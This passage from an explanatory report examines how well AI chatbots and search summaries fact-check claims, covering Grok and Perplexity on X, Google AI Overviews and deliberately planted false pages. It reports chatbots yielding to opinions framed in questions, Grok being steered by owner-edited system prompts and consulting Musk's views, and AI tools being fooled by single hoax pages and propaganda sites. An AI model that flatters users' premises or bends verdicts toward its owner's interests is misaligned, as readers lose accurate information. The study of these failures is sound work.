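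After correcting for the models' strong tendency to answer yes, which produces a lot of contradictions, the researchers found that the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. Without the correction, the range was 71% to 98%. The share would presumably be lower still for a current chatbot that rarely contradicts itself, because the test relies on contradictions to find errors. The claim about the heartburn tablets would have passed the test, because both chatbots had drawn on the same undated article and would have said yes to the recall and no to its opposite.

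### Stronger models

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more accurate. The effect on a layperson who asks a second AI is mixed. Suppose that error rates fall from 10% to 3% while the correlation between the two systems' errors rises from 0.36 to 0.6. The second system then exposes only 39% of the first one's errors, down from 58%, but an answer they agree on is wrong 1.9% of the time, down from 4.8%. Agreement adds less than it did before, but the layperson is still better off because the first answer is more likely to be right. The remaining errors will be harder to catch by asking yet another chatbot.

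These studies did not test whether the strongest models of late 2026 follow this pattern. Chen's pool includes no models newer than June 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch used newer models, mostly from the cheaper tiers. The vendors' higher-priced models repeated the same errors, but the task was grading rather than answering factual questions. Gorbett and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that had it.

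A bigger limitation is that nearly all of these experiments gave each model the same question separately and compared the results. A layperson is more likely to paste the first chatbot's answer into the second and ask whether it is right, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written. Proposals to have models debate each other also depend on the second model staying informative when the first is wrong. These studies did not measure shared error between chatbots with web search, where two unrelated models can read the same page. A search could prevent a shared error by finding the regulator's notice, or cause one by finding the undated article.

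## Asking a chatbot whether a claim is true

On X (formerly Twitter), anyone can tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and ask "is this true?" According to the news site Indicator, this question was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X added the feature in March 2025. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from the first three months and classed 17.8% of the requests as attempts to verify something. Four in five requests were replies to an existing post. Because these exchanges are public, researchers can study them in bulk more easily than private conversations.

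### From the question to the verdict

A user who asks a chatbot "Is this true?" doesn't specify which claim to check, and one post can contain a correct fact, a wrong detail and a misleading implication. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected 47,899 such queries to Grok from January and February 2026 and compared its answers with Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write and X displays when enough raters find them helpful. On 152 posts that Grok judged true, X also displayed notes marking the post as misleading. In 57% of those notes, the volunteers called the central claim false. In another 37%, they did not dispute the central claim but objected to the framing, missing context, a minor detail or outdated information. These shares are rough because a language model sorted the notes and nobody checked its work. A chatbot could make the same kind of mistake with the heartburn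 tablets. The correct answer to "Did the regulator recall heartburn tablets over a contaminant?" is yes, but the recall was three years old and covered another manufacturer's tablets.

The chatbot either answers from what its model learned in training or searches the web first and gives the model the pages it finds. Searching makes a large difference for news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories to six chatbots in February 2026. On the North American stories, the chatbots got 89% to 97% right with web search and 51% to 61% without it. Guessing would have got 20% right. Across all regions, most of the errors that remained with search came from finding no relevant page, or finding one on the same topic with different details. Real questions don't come with five options, and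 when the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%.

Finally, the model writes a verdict and some reasons. Of the posts Grok answered in Wack and Warren's sample, it called 40% true and 38% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20% and declined to judge the rest. Only 30.4% of its answers named or linked a source. The others gave the reader no document to open, since 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or "searches" and 9.8% gave no evidence. The reader can ask for a link, which is probably the most useful follow-up question.

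### How the wording changes the answer

Suzgun and colleagues also added small errors to their questions. One BBC article reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked what percentage the Heritage Foundation had found instead. A chatbot could pass by choosing "insufficient information". Four chatbots scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions but only 19% (GPT-5) to 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but chose the right option only 46% of the time.

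The researchers designed these questions to mislead, and used only 100 per model, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users get wrong answers. But people often build claims into questions without noticing. Someone who asks "Why did the regulator recall these tablets last month?" is telling the chatbot that the recall happened last month. Asking "Has the regulator ever recalled these tablets, and if so when?" avoids that assumption.

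An opinion stated in the question can also sway a chatbot's answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (October 2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions, with and without a sentence giving somebody's view of the answer. The added opinion swayed every model, most when it was presented as shared with the model ("we think") and least when it was credited to another AI. A person who pastes one chatbot's answer into another should therefore probably say that it came from a chatbot and not present it as her own belief. However, the study used one-sentence opinions, and a page of fluent argument may have a different effect.

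In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), models gave less slanted answers when the prompt had them consider the question's presupposition and its opposite before answering. However, Claude Haiku overcorrected on some questions and leaned against whatever the user had suggested. Users can avoid relying on the model to balance the two by asking about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations, as in the contradiction test described earlier.

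### Do chatbots agree with fact-checkers?

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025. Users sent them to Grok or to Perplexity, an AI search engine with its own account on the site. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

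The two bots gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one bot called the post true and the other called it false. On the remaining third, their verdicts differed less sharply. If the posts with opposite verdicts made definite claims, one of the bots was wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 13.6%.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's developer interface did better than the public bot, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

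Wack and Warren cite a revised version of the study from September 2026, with 1,555,275 requests and 188 posts rated by three hired professionals. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap has shrunk from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, mostly because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less often on the larger set.

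It would be easy to read 57.9% as Grok's accuracy, but a bot that was always right would also disagree with fact-checkers whenever they were wrong. Suppose that each post has one correct label out of three (true, false or uncertain), that each fact-checker picks it with probability $q$, and that mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the other two labels. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

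$$q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{2}$$

Agreement of 59.3% between fact-checkers implies that each is right about 75% of the time. A perfect bot would agree with a fact-checker only 75% of the time. A bot that agrees 57.9% of the time would be right on about 73% of posts. By the same calculation, the older figures imply an accuracy of 79% for the fact-checkers, 69% for Perplexity and 65% for Grok.

The assumptions could fail in either direction. If the bot and the fact-checkers rely on the same mistaken report, they will agree while both are wrong, and the bot's real accuracy will be lower than this calculation suggests. But one fact-checker may also label a post "false" and another "uncertain" because they have different thresholds for calling something false, even though neither has made a factual mistake. Agreement with fact-checkers is an imperfect measure of who is right, but it is still worth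 measuring because few better measures exist for new political claims.

### Half of the doubted posts may be true

Wack and Warren estimated what share of the posts that people doubt is false. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. The main check on this estimate also came from an AI. Perplexity's search model rated a sample of the same posts, and its verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts that Perplexity's model could not resolve. The two models may share errors, so these rates could overstate Grok's accuracy. Still, even a fairly inaccurate Grok would be unlikely to produce a nearly even split if almost all doubted posts were false.

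Confirmation of true claims matters even to a reader who only wants falsehoods caught. If a checker flags only falsehoods, she has to interpret the absence of a flag, which is often weak evidence that a claim is true. X displayed a Community Note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Under its rules, X can't display a note confirming that a post is accurate. By Bayes' rule, the absence of a note lowers the chance that a doubted post is false from 49% to 47%.

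Grok does better here because it also gives "true" verdicts, but its wrong "false" verdicts then matter too. If Perplexity's judgments were all correct, a reader who dismissed everything Grok rated false would reject nearly a fifth of the accurate posts she had asked about and still believe about a sixth of the false ones. If she also treated mixed verdicts as warnings, she would reject more accurate posts, since Perplexity judged 100 of the 167 "mixed" claims it could resolve to be accurate. A reader who has already decided to doubt a post may not notice when Grok wrongly rates it false, because the verdict matches her view.

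### Evidence helps more than reasoning

For DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, the test was whether models could reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The Stanford-led team gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims from 18 years of its archive. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so calling a "Mostly True" claim "True" counts as an error. The researchers scored the models with macro F1. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the model's uses of it that match PolitiFact's, and recall $R$ is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model reproduces. The score for a label is

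$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the average over the six labels, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

Without outside sources, the ordinary models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models built to reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average, though one scored lower. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search on and almost never cited a page. DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from search moderate, which is fair as an average but understates the gains for the OpenAI models.

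In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the largest gains came from a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. For each claim, the researchers gave the model the three, six or nine most similar summaries. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best combination's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

However, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six 98% of the time. The models were nearly always given the answer, so the 0.90 mostly measures how well they can recognise a relevant fact-check and repeat its conclusion. This design can't show whether they would reach the same conclusion from the underlying evidence, which is a harder task. Web search had the same problem to some extent, since GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

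That still helps explain why reasoning had a weak effect. A model that was never given a senator's voting record can't deduce it by reasoning for longer. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, but Suzgun and colleagues found the same bottleneck in newer models in February 2026. When those chatbots found the right page, they almost always got the right answer from it.

### Breaking news and borrowed verdicts

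A chatbot may find an existing fact-check of a claim from 2015, but there usually isn't one yet for a claim from this morning. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok typically answered within a minute. Among the few posts that displayed a Community Note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok, and only 5.7% of those posts had a note before the first question. So most people ask when the chatbot has the least information to draw on.

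From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months, Full Fact counted 39 major errors. Many involved photos and videos, but Grok also cited an unrelated council lease as evidence about the new prime minister's office, and one Gemini model invented interventions by King Charles in London's affairs. Full Fact doesn't report how many answers were right, so the error rate is unknown.

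After publication, some chatbots corrected themselves, often citing Full Fact. Every model that had been wrong about a miscaptioned Green Party video got it right the second time. Others repeated their mistakes. Before publication, Grok falsely claimed that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". When asked again, it withdrew this claim but wrongly added that Mamdani was not the mayor.

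OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had tested developer interfaces, not the products most people use, and Google added that the models tested were out of date. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. The objection about interfaces has some force, since Renault and colleagues also found that the same company's chatbot performs differently depending on how people reach it. But Full Fact's articles were presumably online for Gemini to find by the time Google ran its retest, so we can't tell from the retest how Gemini would have done on the first morning.

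During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Grok's answers about a fake video changed within hours, once X displayed a Community Note. The video had 6.8 million views and appeared to show the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport. Users asked Grok about it 353 times, and researchers collected the 312 replies for *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Before the note appeared, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at the airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, and some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times to call the video fake, though it still occasionally got it wrong.

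Real news can make a false claim look better supported. When users asked about another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok called it authentic and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had correctly reported that Iran had struck the city, but had not mentioned the video. Grok was suitably cautious about a post with four million views, which claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently answered that it could not verify this.

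A second chatbot is a poor safeguard in these hours, because both chatbots may find the same early reports. During that war, false posts claimed that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days after the first post, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked 11 chatbots about the claim, and six confirmed it. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X confirmed it too.

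At this stage, people supply most of what the chatbots lack. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site, published 92 articles during the first 40 days of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, the group that runs the site, counted how often Grok named Factnameh in its replies. The number rose from 3 on 27 February to 147 the next day and 214 the day after, and reached 560, in 17 languages, by the ceasefire. Anyone who asked Grok and then found Factnameh's article may have thought they had two sources when they had one. Fact-checkers can also easily withhold their work from chatbots. In a survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI companies' web crawlers and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

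Fact-checkers also mostly publish debunkings. Wack and Warren found that 8% of verdicts across 39 organisations were "true". A chatbot will therefore often find a professional fact-check to support a "false" verdict but seldom one to support a "true" verdict, even though users seem to doubt true and false posts about equally.

Chatbots may be weakening the human fact-checking they draw on. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou in which Community Notes requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. Renault and colleagues also saw a decline but don't claim that Grok caused it. AI can replace some of this work. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a system that searches the web and X and writes Community Notes. It wrote 1,614 notes over three months, and raters across the political spectrum rated them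 better than human notes on the same posts. Those ratings measure helpfulness, so they don't prove the notes were accurate, but they suggest that a system built for checking can do considerably better than a chatbot tagged in a thread.

### Who writes the checker's instructions

A chatbot's owner can also change its verdicts directly, usually through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI's Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, blamed an employee who "thought it would help", and said the company had reversed it.

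Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that somebody made another change to the prompt in May, so that Grok took seriously the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and that xAI essentially confirmed the change. In July, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). This is a serious change for a fact-checking tool, because news reports are much of what it has to check claims against. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that Grok was also instructed in July to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims, and that it then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

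To measure the effect of such edits, the New York Times ran 41 political questions through Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. It concluded that xAI had repeatedly pushed the public version towards conservative positions, sometimes after Musk complained about an answer (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the test). Rerunning the same questions under old prompts is a good way to isolate the effect of the instructions, but 41 questions is a small set, and the test covered political opinions rather than factual verdicts.

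xAI publishes its prompts for Grok, so outsiders can catch some of this. Published prompts don't reveal what a model picked up in training, though. Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, and according to The Decoder nothing in its prompt told it to. The likely reason is that the model had learned who owns xAI. The company then added a line telling Grok to give its "own reasoned perspective", which Willison (2025), a programmer, copied to his blog.

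Asking another company's chatbot helps more with this problem than with most others. Changing companies barely reduced shared error in the experiments described earlier, but an instruction in xAI's prompt has no direct effect on Perplexity's or Google's models. If Grok's verdict on a story about Musk differs from theirs, the owner's interest is one possible explanation. Such edits also make a chatbot's track record less useful, because the owner can change the chatbot overnight without renaming it.

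People already choose their AI fact-checkers partly by politics. In Renault and colleagues' data, users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Yet both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than other posts, so their ratings did not simply follow their users' politics. Earlier research found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people.

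Renault and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When the researchers named the chatbot, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's.

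## AI search summaries and the sources behind them

Unlike people who tag Grok under a post, people who search Google may get an AI's answer without asking for one, because Google often puts a summary, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 65% of the searches phrased as questions and for under 10% of the others. People usually phrase a doubt as a question, so someone who googles a chatbot's claim will often get another AI's summary of what is on the web.

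### How a search engine writes a summary

Before searching, the model rewrites the question as one or more search queries. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which its model might turn into separate searches about herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes the same step and says ChatGPT may draw on its saved memories of the user, so the same question from two people can lead to different searches. A rewritten query can also drop a detail that matters. If the woman with the heartburn tablets asked about a recall "last month" and the model searched only for the drug's name and "recall", it would find recalls from any year.

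The search engine then retrieves pages from its index, its stored record of the web. If nobody has written a good page on a topic, the search engine can't retrieve one. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) calls searches with little reliable material "data voids" and says the company tries not to show overviews for them. The index also contains pages that people wrote with AI, which Google allows if they follow its spam rules.

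The system picks out passages that seem relevant from the retrieved pages, and the model uses them to write an answer. A passage can lose its date or a qualifying sentence in this process. The model can also misread the passage or add something it learned in training.

A link in an AI search summary may not show where a sentence came from, though readers naturally assume it does. According to Google's 2025 document, the models behind AI Mode, its chat-style search, look for further supporting pages while generating a response. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, suggest that Google's system may sometimes write an overview first and find matching links afterwards, though their data could not settle this.

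Opening the links in an AI overview reveals some errors but not others. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon. According to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit, so anyone who opened that page could see that the overview had misreported it. Another overview stated that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a site that none of the cited pages mentioned. The links did not support the claim, though it may still have been true. But when the source is wrong and the overview repeats it, opening the link seems to confirm the error, as would have happened with the undated article about the tablets.

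### How often the links support the text

Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 individual claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages its overview cited. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported: the cited pages did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. People rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The 11% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers did not collect social media posts or videos, and some weather pages had changed before they were read. If the missing posts and videos supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The researchers could not find at least one claim in the sources for 58% of the overviews.

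Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result for health. In September 2026 they searched Google with 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had links, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without any link. In response to a parent whose child had bumped their head, one overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

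Yet health was the best-supported topic in Xu and colleagues' data, at 95%. The two studies used different questions, but Agnoli and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the shorter ones, so question length is unlikely to be the main reason the results differ. The unit each study counted probably matters more. If a sentence makes three claims and each has an 89% chance of support, all three are supported only about 70% of the time, assuming independence. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues seem to have tested each statement against the pages attached to it. Agnoli and colleagues' figure is therefore the better guide for someone who clicks the link beside a sentence, and Xu and colleagues' figure is better for someone who reads all eight or so linked pages.

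Better models have not necessarily made answers easier to check. The AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. Google's AI overviews were 85% accurate with the Gemini 2 model and 91% accurate with Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Land. But over the same period, from October 2025 to February 2026, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). By these figures, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 54% to 40%.

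In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google told The Deep View that the study used one AI to grade another on an old benchmark full of errors, and that people don't search for such questions. The last point is fair, because OpenAI kept only questions that one of its older models had got wrong, so 91% may understate accuracy on everyday lookups. The grader may also have been too strict. Agnoli and colleagues used Oumi's classifier too, and in 16 of its 19 disagreements with human coders, the humans found support and the classifier did not. But the grader would have been strict in both October and February, so this doesn't easily explain the rise.

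Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how good its answer was. They had GPT-4.1 score the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question, and the correlation between these scores and the share of supported statements was 0.01. Overviews without any sources scored about as well as those with them. This may mean that the model mostly answers from what it learned in training. Whatever the cause, readers can tell almost nothing about whether a health answer is good from the links under it until they read them.

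### Errors in answers about news

The largest study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered current affairs questions in 14 languages. A summary by the broadcasters' association AIB, *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common. Attributions were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

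An answer can be true and still count among the 45% because it credits the wrong broadcaster, so these numbers are not rates of factual error. Wrong attributions are still a serious problem for someone checking an answer, because she would follow the attribution to the source. In an earlier test of attribution alone, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong overall, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

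Both tests predate the models that people now use, and the 2026 tests of news answers were designed differently. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, chatbots with web search correctly answered about nine in ten multiple-choice questions on North American news. This suggests that accuracy has improved a good deal, but it doesn't show whether journalists would now be satisfied with the sourcing.

### One page, several confirmations

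Two AI tools can cite different numbers of sources and write in different styles but still depend on the same page. Sometimes they search the same index. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may send queries from business and university accounts to Microsoft's Bing. *Meet the Google-Scraping Startup Used by ChatGPT, Cursor and Perplexity* (Palazzolo, 2025) reported that OpenAI also used Google results collected by the company SerpApi, whose other reported customers include Meta, Apple and Perplexity. A person who checked ChatGPT's answer against Google in 2025 may therefore have relied on the same search results both times. Google has since announced a lawsuit against SerpApi in *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, so the arrangement may have changed.

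Copying has the same effect. For the Oumi figures, Search Engine Land summarised a New York Times article and The Star reprinted it, so somebody who found the figures in both places would still have only one test by one company. Google now puts "Highly Cited" labels on original reporting that other outlets often refer to, according to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*. These labels should help readers get from the copies to the original, though being cited often doesn't make a story true.

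In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that a single web page could get two AI tools to agree on something false. On his own site, he ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a made-up contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. Within 24 hours, both Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had ever searched for the subject, so his page had no competition.

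Germain then wrote a BBC article explaining that the claim was false, and a few blogs covered the story. When a journalist at Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself on top, the AI she asked still named Germain. He suspects that the extra coverage, including his own debunking, was part of the reason. If he is right, denying a claim can make an AI more likely to repeat it, because the denials add to the number of pages that mention it.

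Germain's hoax was silly, but he also found overviews relying on a fake study of a medical product and on promotional articles about personal finance. He reports an estimate that in about 44% of requests for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first.

A false claim can also gain more credible-looking sources as it spreads. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked). By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were presenting it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Researchers then cited it in a peer-reviewed journal. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed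 miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says this strengthened the chatbots' belief in the disease. Anyone who checked then would have found a journal article, which looks like far better evidence than a blog post but relied on the same invention.

If someone publishes a chatbot's false answer on a website and a search engine indexes the page, a later AI search summary can retrieve the page as evidence for the same answer.

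### Planted stories

Governments have stronger reasons than Germain to fill data voids. Pravda, a Russian influence network, creates false news sites, and some chatbots have cited them. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a claim based on a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio. Desmarais reports in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* that six chatbots repeated the claim as fact and several linked to Pravda sites. Across all the audit's false claims, the chatbots failed about 35% of the time. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in the January 2026 round, 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims from the news repeated them more than 28% of the time.

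A test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* in August 2026, sounds far more encouraging. The researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They put the 30 questions to the six chatbots most used in the United States, all with web access, and to the largest search engines. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

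But if three-quarters of the answers debunked the story, about a quarter repeated or muddled it, which is close to the 28% that NewsGuard found in January. The results sound so different largely because NewsGuard reported only how often chatbots fail, while NPR also tested ordinary search links, which did worse. They did worse even though NPR graded them leniently. It failed a page of results only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, though a real user might well click a bad link on a page that passed.

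Other differences in design favoured the chatbots in NPR's test. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit included malicious prompts, written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, which nobody checking a claim in good faith would use. It also covered less popular chatbots, such as Pi, which failed 57% of the time. Desmarais's figures for that audit include five of NPR's six chatbots, which failed just under 30% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for all ten. NPR's design is more relevant to a layperson who asks a major chatbot an honest question, though 30 questions on one kind of falsehood can't support fine distinctions.

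Search summaries did worst, although they debunked the false stories most of the time. They did so less often than the chatbots, and they failed to challenge a story more often than the plain links below them. Google's summaries got most of the questions right, Bing's got most of them wrong, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Google objected that many of the failed responses contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare. Microsoft stopped showing summaries for the failed queries NPR sent it, which fixes those queries but doesn't show how Bing would handle a new false story.

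### Who opens the links

All of these companies tell users to check the sources, but most people apparently don't. Agnoli and colleagues, citing Pew Research Center, write that people who get an overview are less likely to click ordinary results and rarely check the overview against its sources. Xu and colleagues describe a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased the number of searches ending without a click by 33%. Another study estimated that English Wikipedia articles lost about 15% of their traffic.

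Many people used to click on a search result only to get the answer that the summary now gives them, so fewer clicks don't always mean less checking. But people who visited the page also saw who had written it. Germain makes this point about his own hoax. Visitors to his website can see that the man ranked first also wrote the ranking, and a summary can easily leave that out.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* describes changes Google announced in May 2026 to encourage visits to linked sites, including link previews and more links placed near the text they support. Placing links closer to the text makes checking quicker, but it may not make the links more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues collected their poorly supported overviews four months after the announcement.

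### Lateral reading and the original document

Teachers of digital literacy recommend lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to see what others say about its source. This relies on third parties' appraisals, one of the kinds of evidence on Goldman's list. It works for laypeople because finding out who runs a website takes much less expertise than judging its medical claims. But a person who looks up a website today may get an AI summary instead of a list of other people's opinions. The model selects which opinions go into the summary, and they may include the website's description of itself.

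A user can return to the ordinary list of results with Google's Web filter, which shows only text links, according to *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. In Agnoli and colleagues' data, the overviews cited only 44% of the top five ordinary results, so scrolling down usually turns up pages that the summary did not use. Xu and colleagues found that the first three ordinary results came from slightly more credible websites than the overview's sources, but that the first page as a whole was less credible than those sources.

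AI is still useful for finding sources. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that outside his own field he now prefers to start with chatbots or Google's AI Mode. They sometimes comment on where a claim came from, and once found him a debunking that existed only in Turkish. He also recommends asking the chatbot to recheck the evidence and sources, because he says the second answer is usually better. This is good advice for finding sources, but the experiments on repeated sampling showed that a second answer from the same chatbot is weak confirmation of the first.

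Opening the original paper would have exposed bixonimania as fake. Its acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and the text stated, "This entire paper is made up." Lateral reading would not have exposed it once the journal had cited the paper, because researchers who had evidently not read it now appeared to vouch for it.

An original document also contains what the summary left out. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost in Agnoli and colleagues' test. Checking each sentence against its link can't reveal a missing warning, but reading the whole page might. Going to the source is even more worthwhile when the summary names it without linking to it. Meta AI told NPR's researchers that the French magazine Le Point had reported on Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, but the story came from a video impersonating the magazine.

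A linked page that doesn't support the answer is only weak evidence that the answer is false. In Oumi's February figures, 51 of every 100 answers were correct but not fully supported, and only 9 were wrong. Even if all 9 also lacked full support, 85% of the answers without full support would still be correct. The reader has no more evidence than before she clicked, and needs another document to check the answer.

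## Reverse image search and chatbots that read photos

The woman with the heartburn tablets checked her news photo with a detector, which correctly estimated that AI had not made it. A reverse image search, which searches with a picture instead of words, would probably have shown her the same crates at the same incinerator in news reports from three years earlier. She could also have uploaded the photo to a chatbot and asked where it came from, but it might have given her only a plausible story instead of pictures she could compare with her own.

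### Fingerprints and descriptions

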